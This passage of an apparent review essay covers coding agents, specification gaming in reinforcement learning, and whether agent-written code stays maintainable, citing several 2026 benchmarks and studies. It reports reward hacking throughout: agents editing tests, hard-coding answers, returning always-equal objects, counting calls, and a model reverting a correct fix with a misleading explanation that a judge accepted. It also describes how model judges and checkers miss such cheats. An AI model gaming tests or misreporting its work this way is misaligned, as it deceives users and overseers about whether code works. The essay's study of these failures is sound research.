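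*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to a before-and-after test. It compares four pairs of open models in which the second had received further training in reasoning, including reinforcement learning. The second model cheated more in every pair, with a relative increase of 32 to 170 per cent. In the coding settings, the rate of cheating rose by an average of 301 per cent, to about four times the original rate.

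Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes didn't get far enough in a task to be able to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether the models learned particular cheats in training or a more general way of reasoning that leads to cheating.

*Countdown-Code* has the best controls. Its models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and they could edit both the puzzle and the test that checked it. Because the correct answer is easy to verify, the researchers could measure cheating exactly while rewarding only the test result. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle.

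The researchers then trained models to imitate example solutions before the reinforcement learning. A stronger model had written about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the roughly 15,600 that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of those passed by cheating. After imitation alone, the models still hardly cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96 per cent of its attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

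When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that, for this model, the examples introduced the cheating and reinforcement learning amplified it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with different training data, 10 per cent of which showed cheating. Its model also quickly learned to exploit the test when only the test result counted.

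The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the share that cheated rose from 3 per cent before training on the number puzzle to 38 per cent afterwards. The model had learned to override the test in the puzzle but hard-coded visible answers on HumanEval, so it seems to have learned something broader than one way of cheating.

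*Coding or Cheating?* argues that a similar process explains current behaviour. Nearly every model in the study tried to recover the solution on hard problems, even though the set-up had removed it. The paper attributes this to training environments that leaked their answers. This explanation fits the other evidence, but the behaviour alone isn't enough to establish how a model acquired it.

### Do models write messy code because they never have to maintain it?

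Some programmers suspect that the same kind of training also explains poor structure. They think a model learns to pass the current tests without making its code easy to change, because training never requires it to change that code later. A missing check can lose the model its reward, while an unnecessary one is barely penalised, so the model learns to add checks for situations that can't occur. Each of these checks adds another branch to the code.

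Much training works roughly as this conjecture assumes. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team turns a completed change from a real project into a task, has the model attempt it, and rewards the model if the tests pass. The tests check only the final state of the project, and the model never has to build on its own solution in a later task. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) argues that short tasks like these can't cover the whole process of software development. It builds longer tasks that require more work connecting the parts of a program.

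The state of agents' code also fits the conjecture. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* had models make a second change to either human or agent code, and found agent code less maintainable overall. In SlopCodeBench, much of the erosion seemed to be present in the first version. A model that had copied the average structure of human code should have done better, although the benchmark's programs don't closely match the human projects.

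None of this shows that the training caused the poor structure. A model may write long functions because it can't yet plan a better design, or because repeating code takes it little effort. Training on longer tasks may already provide some of the missing pressure towards good structure, since an agent that works for hours has to build on its own earlier code.

Direct evidence would require a training experiment. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve AI-written code, found no well-documented study that rewarded a model for maintainability and then measured the result with independent tools. The review also shows that a simple reward for quality would not be enough, because models trained only to score well on code quality learned to submit empty programs or comments, which contain no bad code.

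*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) comes close to such an experiment. Its training method compares passing solutions and gives more credit to the higher-quality ones. Pass rates improved late in training, and the agents needed fewer steps. This suggests that developers can reward quality without sacrificing correctness, but higher pass rates don't show that the programs became easier to maintain.

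An easier first test would run the four pairs of models from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues on SlopCodeBench. If the conjecture is right, the second model in each pair should write more eroded code than the first on the features that both get working. To also test the remedy, developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with one copy starting each task from a human-written project and the other extending its own earlier work.

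### Why less cheating need not mean better structure

Penalising programs that cheat doesn't favour well-organised honest programs over tangled ones. Suppose 100 passing programs consist of 10 cheats, 45 tangled programs and 45 well-organised ones. If training eliminates the cheats and changes nothing else, the tangled and well-organised shares each rise from 45 to 50 per cent.

Current models can cheat rarely and still write poorly structured code. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1 per cent of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark, but its code is more eroded than the human average on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard, even at its highest effort setting. So is the code of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model with the lowest cheating rate.

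## Does poor structure matter if the tests pass?

The eroded code of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 matters only if it makes later work harder. Programmers developed their rules of good design for people, who read slowly and forget things. If agents do all the later work, those rules may no longer serve a purpose. Experiments so far partly support this view, though most did not vary the architecture. Untidy code makes agents slightly less efficient, but much of their trouble with agent-written code comes from bugs that earlier changes left behind.

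### The case that it doesn't

Mark Seemann, who wrote *Code That Fits in Your Head*, argues in a July 2026 essay on his ploeh blog that the reasons for writing well-structured code have so far all depended on human cognition. Long functions, obscure names and tightly connected parts are bad because people struggle to follow them, so those reasons would no longer apply if people stopped reading code.

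In a later comment, Seemann gives duplication as an example. A person can't search a whole program for every copy of a rule, but a computer may be able to find all the copies and change them together. If so, the copied-rates version of the shop program is no worse than the shared-table version, because an agent that adds Spain can update all three places.

The case for tolerating poor structure is stronger when code is cheap to rewrite. Running GPT-5.5 on a *SlopCodeBench* problem cost about $8 on average, including all the checkpoints. The owner of a tangled program that small could have an agent rewrite it from scratch. Even Sumner's port of Bun, a far larger program, took only 11 days.

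A strong test suite might also be all a user needs. Regehr had Codex repair Claude's C Compiler and did not want to understand the code. On this view, source code becomes like the machine code a compiler produces, which hardly anyone reads or expects to be elegant.

Seemann says code quality still matters as long as people are responsible for the code. Even in a future language designed for models, he expects some programs could be harder to change than others, or take more tokens to understand. Models could then accumulate technical debt, the extra work that earlier shortcuts create, in a form that people can't diagnose. He says he doesn't know whether code quality will matter once models write everything.

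The argument about duplication depends on agents finding every copy. If an agent correctly updates each copy with probability 0.99, it will get all the copies right 97 per cent of the time when there are three, but only 74 per cent of the time when there are 30. The study of code reuse showed that current agents don't read code exhaustively.

Rewriting has a similar weakness, because the new program must reproduce everything users rely on. Even the port of Bun introduced new bugs, although the old code was available to copy from.

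### Do agents struggle with later changes?

In SlopCodeBench, agents did worse and spent more as they extended their own programs. The core pass rate is the share of checkpoints where the program passes every test of behaviour that the specification states or shows. It fell from 64.6 per cent at the start of a problem to 35.5 per cent at the end, while the average cost per checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2. No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any of the 36 problems.

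This could be because eroded code is harder to extend, but there are other possible explanations. Later checkpoints may be harder in themselves, and a larger program takes more reading even if it is well organised. Orlanski and colleagues also scored all remaining checkpoints in a problem as zero if an agent crashed partway through it.

Old mistakes also lower the strict solve rate, which requires a program to pass the tests from earlier checkpoints too. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1 per cent of checkpoints, but all the new and old tests at only 14.8 per cent, so almost half of the checkpoints that passed the new tests failed an old one. The core pass rate leaves out the old tests, so failing them can't directly explain why that rate falls, although an old bug can still break a new feature.

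When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of sloppy habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict solve rate also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent, and its core rate dropped slightly. If erosion were the main cause of the failures, reducing it should have raised these rates. But the longer instructions may have distracted the agents from correctness, and erosion may not measure the parts of architecture that matter most.

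*SWE-Milestone*, originally called EvoClaw, rules out harder tasks as an explanation by testing agents on the same tasks in two ways. The tasks are 98 milestones, or groups of related changes, from the histories of seven open-source projects. In the isolated version, the agent starts each milestone from the project's own code, while in the chained version it builds on its own earlier work. Leading models scored over 80 per cent on isolated milestones, but none scored above 38.03 per cent on chained ones.

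These figures, which Orlanski and colleagues call pass rates, are the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so they stay low if either is low. Recall is the share of newly required tests that pass, and precision is roughly the share of changed test results that are improvements. If an agent makes 16 of 20 required tests pass but breaks 48 tests that used to pass, its recall is 80 per cent, its precision about 26 per cent and its score about 39 per cent. Complete success was much rarer, and no model fully completed more than 13.37 per cent of the chained milestones.

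The drop shows that agents do worse on code they have already changed, but that code contains their bugs as well as their design. During a project, the agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate while broken tests accumulated. A language model reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's failures and attributed about 57 per cent of them to logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing but changed it incorrectly. The only other categories were missing parts and unnecessary changes, so the model could not have attributed any failures directly to poor structure.

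*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents maintain code through continuous integration, the practice of running tests after every change. Agents start with an old version of a real project and try to pass the tests of a later version, on average 233 days newer. In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, which a "programmer" agent implements. The original benchmark had 100 tasks, but the published release used in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) has 226.

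Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. SWE-CI's main score can give later rounds more weight, on the theory that poor early decisions slow later progress. But an agent that passed every test in the first round would get full marks, however tangled its code. The tests also stay the same throughout, so SWE-CI itself has agents repeatedly revise code against a fixed suite.

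SWE-CI doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because every agent starts each task from the same human code. Chen, Xu and colleagues also suggest that agents finish the easy requirements first, which leaves the hard ones for later rounds. On tasks where the agents' code passed the same tests as the human developers' code, all 20 models generally scored lower than the developers on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. However, nobody then asked the agents to extend both the human code and their own.

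### The same task with different starting code

A fairer test gives an agent the same change to make in two versions of a program. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* did this 1,996 times, comparing the developers' code with the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on their own code, but two-thirds of their programs were already failing some earlier tests. Among programs that passed those tests and did not already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

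This is strong evidence for the sceptic, since the disadvantage disappeared along with the known bugs. But the architecture had little chance to decay. Half of the projects had at most about 1,700 lines of Python, a typical change affected 17 lines, and each series contained only three changes.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* found that agents often had more trouble fixing issues in agent-written code than in human code, even when both passed the same tests. The researchers emptied some functions in real projects and had agents fill them in again. Agents then tried to fix a real issue in either the agent-written version or the human original. They did worse on the agent-written version in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points.

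The complexity of the inherited code did not predict these failures. A better predictor was whether the first agent had changed how the code checked its input or handled errors, for example by returning a default value where the human code reported an error. Among tasks that succeeded on only one version, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high when the first agent had made such a change. The tests missed these differences in behaviour, which is evidence against the idea that passing tests is enough. The result is little evidence about architecture, because the agents only filled in functions that a human had already laid out.

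Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared cleaner and messier versions of code that behaved the same. They had agents either clean up a messy codebase or make a clean one messier, for example by duplicating logic and merging small functions into larger ones. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 per cent on the messier code.

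The cleaner code did save some work. The agent read 7.1 per cent fewer tokens and returned 34 per cent less often to files it had already edited. The saving in tokens rose to 10.7 per cent on tasks that involved several modules. On tasks centred on one dense piece of code, the agent read 1.8 per cent more tokens in the cleaner version, where the logic was spread over more functions. Results for single tasks ranged from 47 per cent fewer tokens to 44 per cent more.

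Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, whose analyser defined "clean" in the study, so they had an interest in finding a larger benefit from clean code. Both versions of the code shared the same architecture, and the agent never had to build on its own changes. The study therefore measures the effect of local mess on a single task and doesn't test how a poor overall design affects work over many tasks.

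Weaker models may have more trouble with messy code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to tidy short Python programs without changing the programs' behaviour. Qwen3-Coder broke 19 per cent of the programs that scored well on a code-quality measure and 28 per cent of those that scored poorly. The four other mid-sized models also broke low-scoring programs more often. For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 4 and 5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

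This suggests that messy code hinders agents less as they improve, but the two groups contained different programs, so the messier ones may also have solved harder problems. Two of the researchers work at CodeScene, which sells the measure. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) kept each program's behaviour fixed while rewriting its code. One set-up's success rate fell by 6.7 points, but three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of that drop, and no set-up had a clear drop on both benchmarks.

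Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, varied the architecture by having Claude Opus 4.8 make the same 60 changes to two versions of a pet clinic web application. In the version built with Spring, a widely used Java framework, each new rule went into an existing function. In the version built with OfficeFloor, each rule became a new function in a pipeline.

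The version with more concentrated code did better on every measure of comprehension, cost and time, although conventional advice would favour the pipeline. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, so the result goes against his interest. Still, the model had probably seen far more Spring code in training. All 60 changes concerned one part of the application, so it helped to have the relevant code in one place. Both versions were reasonable designs, so the study doesn't show how an agent performs with a bad one.

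None of these experiments follows a well-organised and a badly organised version of the same large program through a long series of changes. Researchers could create such a pair by having experienced programmers reorganise one copy of a finished SlopCodeBench program without changing its behaviour. Agents could then add the same features to both copies. If the two copies passed and failed the same tests before the agents started, inherited bugs would be much less likely to explain any difference in the results.

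### It depends on the program

Poor structure doesn't matter in a throwaway script, such as one written to rename the files in a folder once, because only the result matters. Structure starts to matter if other people begin to depend on the script.

The sceptic is also mostly right about a program with a complete and stable specification, such as a JSON parser, as long as the tests cover that specification well. Such a program will need few later changes, so there is little for a poor design to make harder. But the design can still determine whether the program meets its specification, as it did for the SQL database. Good tests can expose a failure to meet the specification without anyone reading the code, though an agent may have to change the architecture to fix it.

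For a reusable library, structure is part of the requirements. The single-file table from the Fluent UI experiment contained nothing that other applications could import, and this would be a problem even if agents were writing those applications.

The hardest case is a system whose requirements will change. Its existing tests can't check requirements nobody has thought of yet. Even with extensive tests, new features in Claude's C Compiler kept breaking old ones. Whether a reorganisation is worth paying for depends on how much the poor structure costs. If poor structure adds only 7 per cent to the cost of each change, a reorganisation that costs as much as ten changes pays for itself after about 143 further changes. If poor structure makes an agent miss the refund code when the shop expands to Spain, that single change could cost the owner far more than the reorganisation.

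## What reduces the damage?

Reorganising a program repairs damage after the test loop has done it. To prevent that damage, researchers have tried adding tests, restricting access to them, asking agents for cleaner code, having agents review their own work and prescribing an architecture. Each has helped in some cases, but several made programs less correct, and none has reliably protected their structure.

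### Adding tests that combine features

The SQL database passed every visible test with four separate handlers because those tests covered one feature at a time. If the visible tests also combine features, separate handlers should fail while the agent can still replace them.

Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of the visible suite while keeping the held-out suite the same. The first version contained only the usual single-feature tests, the second added tests of combined features, and the third added combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out suite.

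On the SQL database, the added combinations cut the validation gap from 35 points to 9. Each of the 11 held-out tests is worth about 9 points, so the gap shrank from roughly four tests to one. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues think the extra compiler tests imposed conflicting requirements on closely interdependent code. An agent that can't find a design that satisfies all the tests may satisfy them one at a time, which is how the handlers came about.

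The database result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the architecture improved. The agent may have built a shared list of columns, or it may have patched each handler until the new queries worked. If the visible score includes the added tests, the gap can also shrink because those tests are harder and lower the visible score, even if the program does no better on the held-out tests.

More tests of the same kind won't expose behaviour that the suite leaves out altogether. Claude's C Compiler passed more than 900 difficult tests and still accepted invalid programs, because every test program was valid. Adding a few dozen invalid programs to the suite would probably have improved the compiler more than adding another 900 valid ones.

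### Held-out tests and model judges

A developer can also check the agent's finished programs and reject bad ones. Two benchmarks seem to conflict on whether held-out tests help identify them. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to what a language model could find by reading the code, whereas Zhao and colleagues base their whole benchmark on such tests.

Gabor and colleagues made their held-out suite from a random sample of each problem's ordinary tests, while Zhao and colleagues wrote new tests that combine features. In the shop program, hiding a second German order would catch an agent that had stored the total of the first. It would not catch the discount function with a branch for each combination, because that function handles German orders correctly. A hidden test that used SPRING together with a member's discount would catch it, even though the agent that wrote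 it had not cheated.

A random sample of hidden tests is therefore mainly useful against hard-coded answers. On the unambiguous problems in EvilGenie, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the hidden tests. A developer who accepts that some unsound heuristics will get through could run the hidden tests first, so that a model doesn't have to read every program.

EvilGenie gave model judges the problem and the finished program, and the judges classed the program as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On 290 programs for clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But Gabor and colleagues reviewed mainly the programs that some method had flagged, so they could have missed cheats that no method detected. On the nine ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two cases. The judges did not have the tests, so they could mistake code written to match a faulty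 test for an honest error.

Judges do worse on larger programs, where architecture matters most. In *ImpossibleBench*, two Claude models acting as judges detected 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on repairs to projects with many files. In one of those repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make the Django web framework stop using two outdated option names. It wrote a correct fix. When that failed the altered test, it reversed the fix to prefer an outdated name, and the judge accepted its explanation that this preserved backward compatibility.

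### How held-out tests wear out

A held-out suite can expose a bad program only while developers keep its results from the agent. If a held-out query fails on the SQL database and a developer gives that query to the agent, it becomes a visible test. The agent can then make the GROUP BY handler search one more table so that the query passes. The held-out score rises, but similar queries that are in neither suite still fail.

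The same thing happens more slowly if the developer passes on no queries and uses the scores only to choose between versions. Suppose an agent produces 20 versions of a program, each of which would pass 80 per cent of all the tests anyone might write. On a held-out suite of 100 tests, their scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the highest will be about 87 on average. A developer who reports that score overstates the version's quality by about 7 points, because the same version would score about 80 on a new suite.

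A larger suite reduces the error. With 1,000 tests, the best version would score about 82. The error is also smaller if the versions share much of their code, because they tend to pass and fail the same tests. But the error grows with each round of selection, so a loop that runs for hundreds of steps needs a second reserved set of tests that nobody uses until the last edit.

### Restricting access to the tests

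Developers can make tests read-only, so that an agent can't edit them, or hide them, so that it can't fit its code to them. *ImpossibleBench* compared both restrictions with full access, using altered repair tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only tests restored performance on the original tasks, and they helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests.

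Making the test file read-only doesn't stop an agent from cheating in its own code. One altered test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 tried five times with a correct program, then wrapped the error code in an object that compares as equal to any string. Another test expected two different answers to the same call, so Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the program count the calls and change its answer on the second.

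Failing repeatedly seems to encourage cheating. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average pass rate on the solvable tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent, but their cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent. Letting agents stop and ask for a person to intervene had a much larger effect, cutting GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. For most models, this option reduced performance on the solvable tasks only slightly.

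Developers can also close specific loopholes. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes one in the scoring of graphics routines. The scorer runs a reference routine to get the correct output, then runs the agent's version. If the agent's version requests memory without clearing it, it may receive the memory that still holds the correct output and pass without calculating every value. The fix is to keep the reference output in place until the check is over, so that the agent's version can't be given the same memory. The set-up also includes automatic code inspection and an instruction not to cheat, but it doesn't rely on the instruction to prevent cheating.

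These measures do little for architecture. Ma and colleagues hid the source of their tests, but several agents still left the library unused. Agents given no tests built real but incomplete libraries. Hiding the test results as well as the source may therefore protect the structure, but it also removes the feedback the agent needs to make the program work.

### Asking for cleaner code

Instructions are the cheapest remedy, and they can change what the agent writes in its first draft. *SlopCodeBench* tested two prompts against its usual one, which simply asks for a solution. The anti-slop prompt lists wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid, and the plan-first prompt requires a written plan before any code. GPT-5.5 had the best strict solve rate with the usual prompt, and these are its results:

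| Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Core pass rate | Strict solve rate | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.49 | 0.32 | 66.8% | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 63.3% | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 67.3% | 8.2% | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the code much tidier, and with the anti-slop prompt its average erosion was below that of the human repositories. But the code still declined from this better starting point. The quality measures worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint across GPT-5.5 and two other OpenAI models. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with cleaner code than it started with.

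A better start still helps. Erosion normally rises by about 0.026 per checkpoint, so a reduction of 0.28 offsets more than ten checkpoints of increase. That may be enough for a program that its owner will extend only a few times.

The loss of correctness is less certain. The strict solve rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. GPT-5.5 solved 18 and 16 of the 196 checkpoints with these prompts, down from 29. Because the strict rate also requires code to pass the tests from earlier checkpoints, a few unlucky early mistakes could account for much of the drop. The core pass rate fell with one prompt and rose slightly with the other.

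Agents also have to weigh an instruction against whatever the loop rewards. SlopCodeBench hides its tests, so its agents had no visible score to weigh against the request for tidy code. When agents could run a test suite, the warning in Ma and colleagues' prompt did not reliably keep them using the library.

### Having the agent review its own search

An agent well into a search may not notice that its recent gains come from a quirk of the scoring. Pausing to review the search might help. Zhao and colleagues tested such reviews in their earlier study of graphics routines and optimisation problems. The model saw the versions tried so far with their scores, along with the changes between versions, and had to judge whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, that finding went into the prompts for later steps, but the scoring stayed the same.

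They tried reviews at random steps and reviews after every new best score. The table gives the share of runs in which the visible score improved but the real result did not:

| When the agent reviewed its search | Graphics routines | Optimisation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
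| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the settings cut the rate on graphics routines by 17 and 19 points. Anyone who adopts the 15 per cent setting will probably need to retune it, because there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15 per cent of steps should help when reviewing 10 or 20 per cent does nothing. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, since that is when an exploit would enter the search. This setting gave the best result on graphics routines but the worst on optimisation problems.

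Even the good results may be weaker than they seem. If an agent became more cautious after a review and so found no visible speed-up, the rate would fall even though nothing got faster.

The review is also weak by design, because the model can object to an exploit but the search still keeps whichever program scores highest. In the C compiler run, a review might have recognised the lookup table as a cheat, but AIDE would still have returned it unless a later program beat its score of 97 per cent. To prevent this, a reviewer needs the authority to reject a program. The reviewing agents in the port of Bun had that authority, and Carlini assigned separate agents to improve the design, but neither project compared its results with a run without these agents.

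Rewriting the agent may work better than asking it to reflect. Srikanth and colleagues had one agent repeatedly rewrite another, and reward hacking on graphics routines declined, even though the grade used to select the rewrites never measured reward hacking. They can't say which of the rewrites reduced it.

### Prescribing an architecture

A fixed test suite doesn't determine the code's architecture, so an owner who cares about the architecture could specify it. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* shows what may happen if they don't. In its experiment, agents built a service for managing projects and tasks. The intended design had separate services for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications, which could communicate only by sending messages through a shared channel called an event bus.

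In three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the functional requirements without the design. Each time, it implemented all 25 required web addresses and produced a working demo, but it kept the program's data in one shared store and did not build an event bus. A language model scored these programs 5.08 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.42 for programs written from a prose description of the design.

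Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because the judge marked the programs on how well they followed a design that their author had never seen. A shared store may be a good choice for a service this small. The score for general code quality is a fairer comparison, and it rose from 7.33 to 9.00 with the description, while token use stayed about the same.

A prescribed design also gives the agent more to get wrong. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same small publishing service, with articles, comments and user profiles, under increasingly strict requirements. The loosest version specified only the web framework. Others also required a layered architecture, a particular database, or a particular library for accessing it. The same 291 assertions checked the service's behaviour in every case, and separate programs checked whether the code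 followed the required structure.

For agents that did reasonably well on the loosest version, the share of assertions passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points on the strictest. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in one requirement and estimated that the layered architecture lowered the share by 9.1 points, while requiring a PostgreSQL database lowered it by 19.3 and a SQLite database by 14.3. So "constraint decay" is only partly due to architecture, since connecting a service to a real database adds work of its own.

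The architecture's effect on correctness also varied a great deal between models. When the layered architecture was the only addition, GPT-5.2 fell from 78.2 to 49.3 per cent of assertions passed, and Kimi K2.5 from 85.4 to 70.9. MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better with the architecture in both agent programs that ran the model. These figures come from only 12 runs at each level, but they suggest that some models could already follow a layered design without losing correctness. Current models are well ahead of all three and may be able to do this more easily.

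The agents mostly followed the required structure. A program that broke a structural rule scored zero, yet removing that penalty raised no average score by more than 2.7 points. Failing services were usually layered properly but returned wrong answers. An owner who prescribes an architecture therefore accepts more bugs in exchange for structure, at least at first. That could be worthwhile for a program that will be changed for years, but Dente and colleagues did not have anyone extend the services, so the benefit remains unmeasured.

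The form of a requirement may matter as much as its content. In the project-management study, the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, implemented a third of the required web addresses when it read the design as prose, and all of them when it read the design as code that already declared each service's functions. The study also cites *CodeSpec*, in which agents passed 71.8 per cent of complex tasks when automatic checks of the architecture gave them feedback as they worked, compared with 43.8 per cent when they had only a written specification.

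### Putting structure into the score

Feedback like this brings structure into the test loop. The shared-table and copied-rates versions of the shop program have the same pass rate, but a structural measure could separate them. An owner might subtract 0.2 times the erosion from the pass rate. A program that passes 99 per cent of its tests with an erosion of 0.4 would then score 0.91, and one that passes them all with an erosion of 0.6 would score 0.88. The loop would keep the first program because its better organisation outweighs its failed tests.

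But the agent can now raise its score by lowering the measure. Splitting every long function in the second program into arbitrary pieces would bring its erosion to zero and add 0.12 to its score, whereas fixing the first program's last failing tests would add only 0.01. Much of the improvement Chapados and colleagues measured came from splitting functions. Verbosity is just as easy to manipulate. If 60 of a program's 200 lines are wasteful, adding 100 useless lines that match none of the listed patterns lowers its verbosity from 0.30 to 0.20.

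A structural score should also measure something that affects later work, and erosion may not. In *SlopCodeBench*, a program's erosion had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with the cost of that checkpoint (0.17). The number of lines in the program predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. These figures mix different problems and models, which could hide a real effect, but they are a poor basis for accepting less correct behaviour in exchange for lower erosion.

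Fixed rules avoid some of this, because once a program complies with a rule, there is nothing to gain from optimising it further against that rule. Rust's ban on circular dependencies between packages worked this way in the port of Bun. But a rule only covers what it can detect. For example, the shop's owner could add a test that searches the source code and fails if 0.19 appears anywhere outside the tax table. An agent could pass that test by writing 19 / 100 in the refund code, perhaps without intending to deceive.

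This happens with real checkers too. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, an automatic checker found no violations in 11 of 90 programs that the judge marked at 5 or below for following the rules. Some of these programs obeyed the ban on one service importing another's code but still bypassed the event bus by passing the other service in when the program started. The three programs written without the design had no event bus, yet the checker gave them an average compliance score of 96.8 per cent.

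The model judge was an unreliable substitute. It gave one program full marks for following the rules even though the checker had found a forbidden import. When GPT-5 marked a sample of the same programs, its architecture scores correlated only moderately with the first judge's (0.51). A loop that selected programs by one judge's scores would probably overfit to that judge's scoring habits.

A check based on the ablation in Ma and colleagues' audit is harder to satisfy by accident. In the shop, the owner would change the German rate in the shared table to 25 per cent and run the program again. The checkout total, the invoice and the refund should all change. If the refund stays the same, it has its own copy of the rate, however that copy is written. For a library, the equivalent is to disable each main function and require some test to fail. An agent that knew about the check could still get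 round it, for instance by calling the library and discarding the result, but it would have to do so deliberately.

The most direct measure would be to give the finished program to a fresh agent, ask for a feature the first agent was not told about, and score the program by how much work the change takes and how much it breaks. This requires an extra agent run for every program scored. The owner would also have to keep changing the request, because a loop that always requested the same feature would come to favour programs in which that feature is easy to add.
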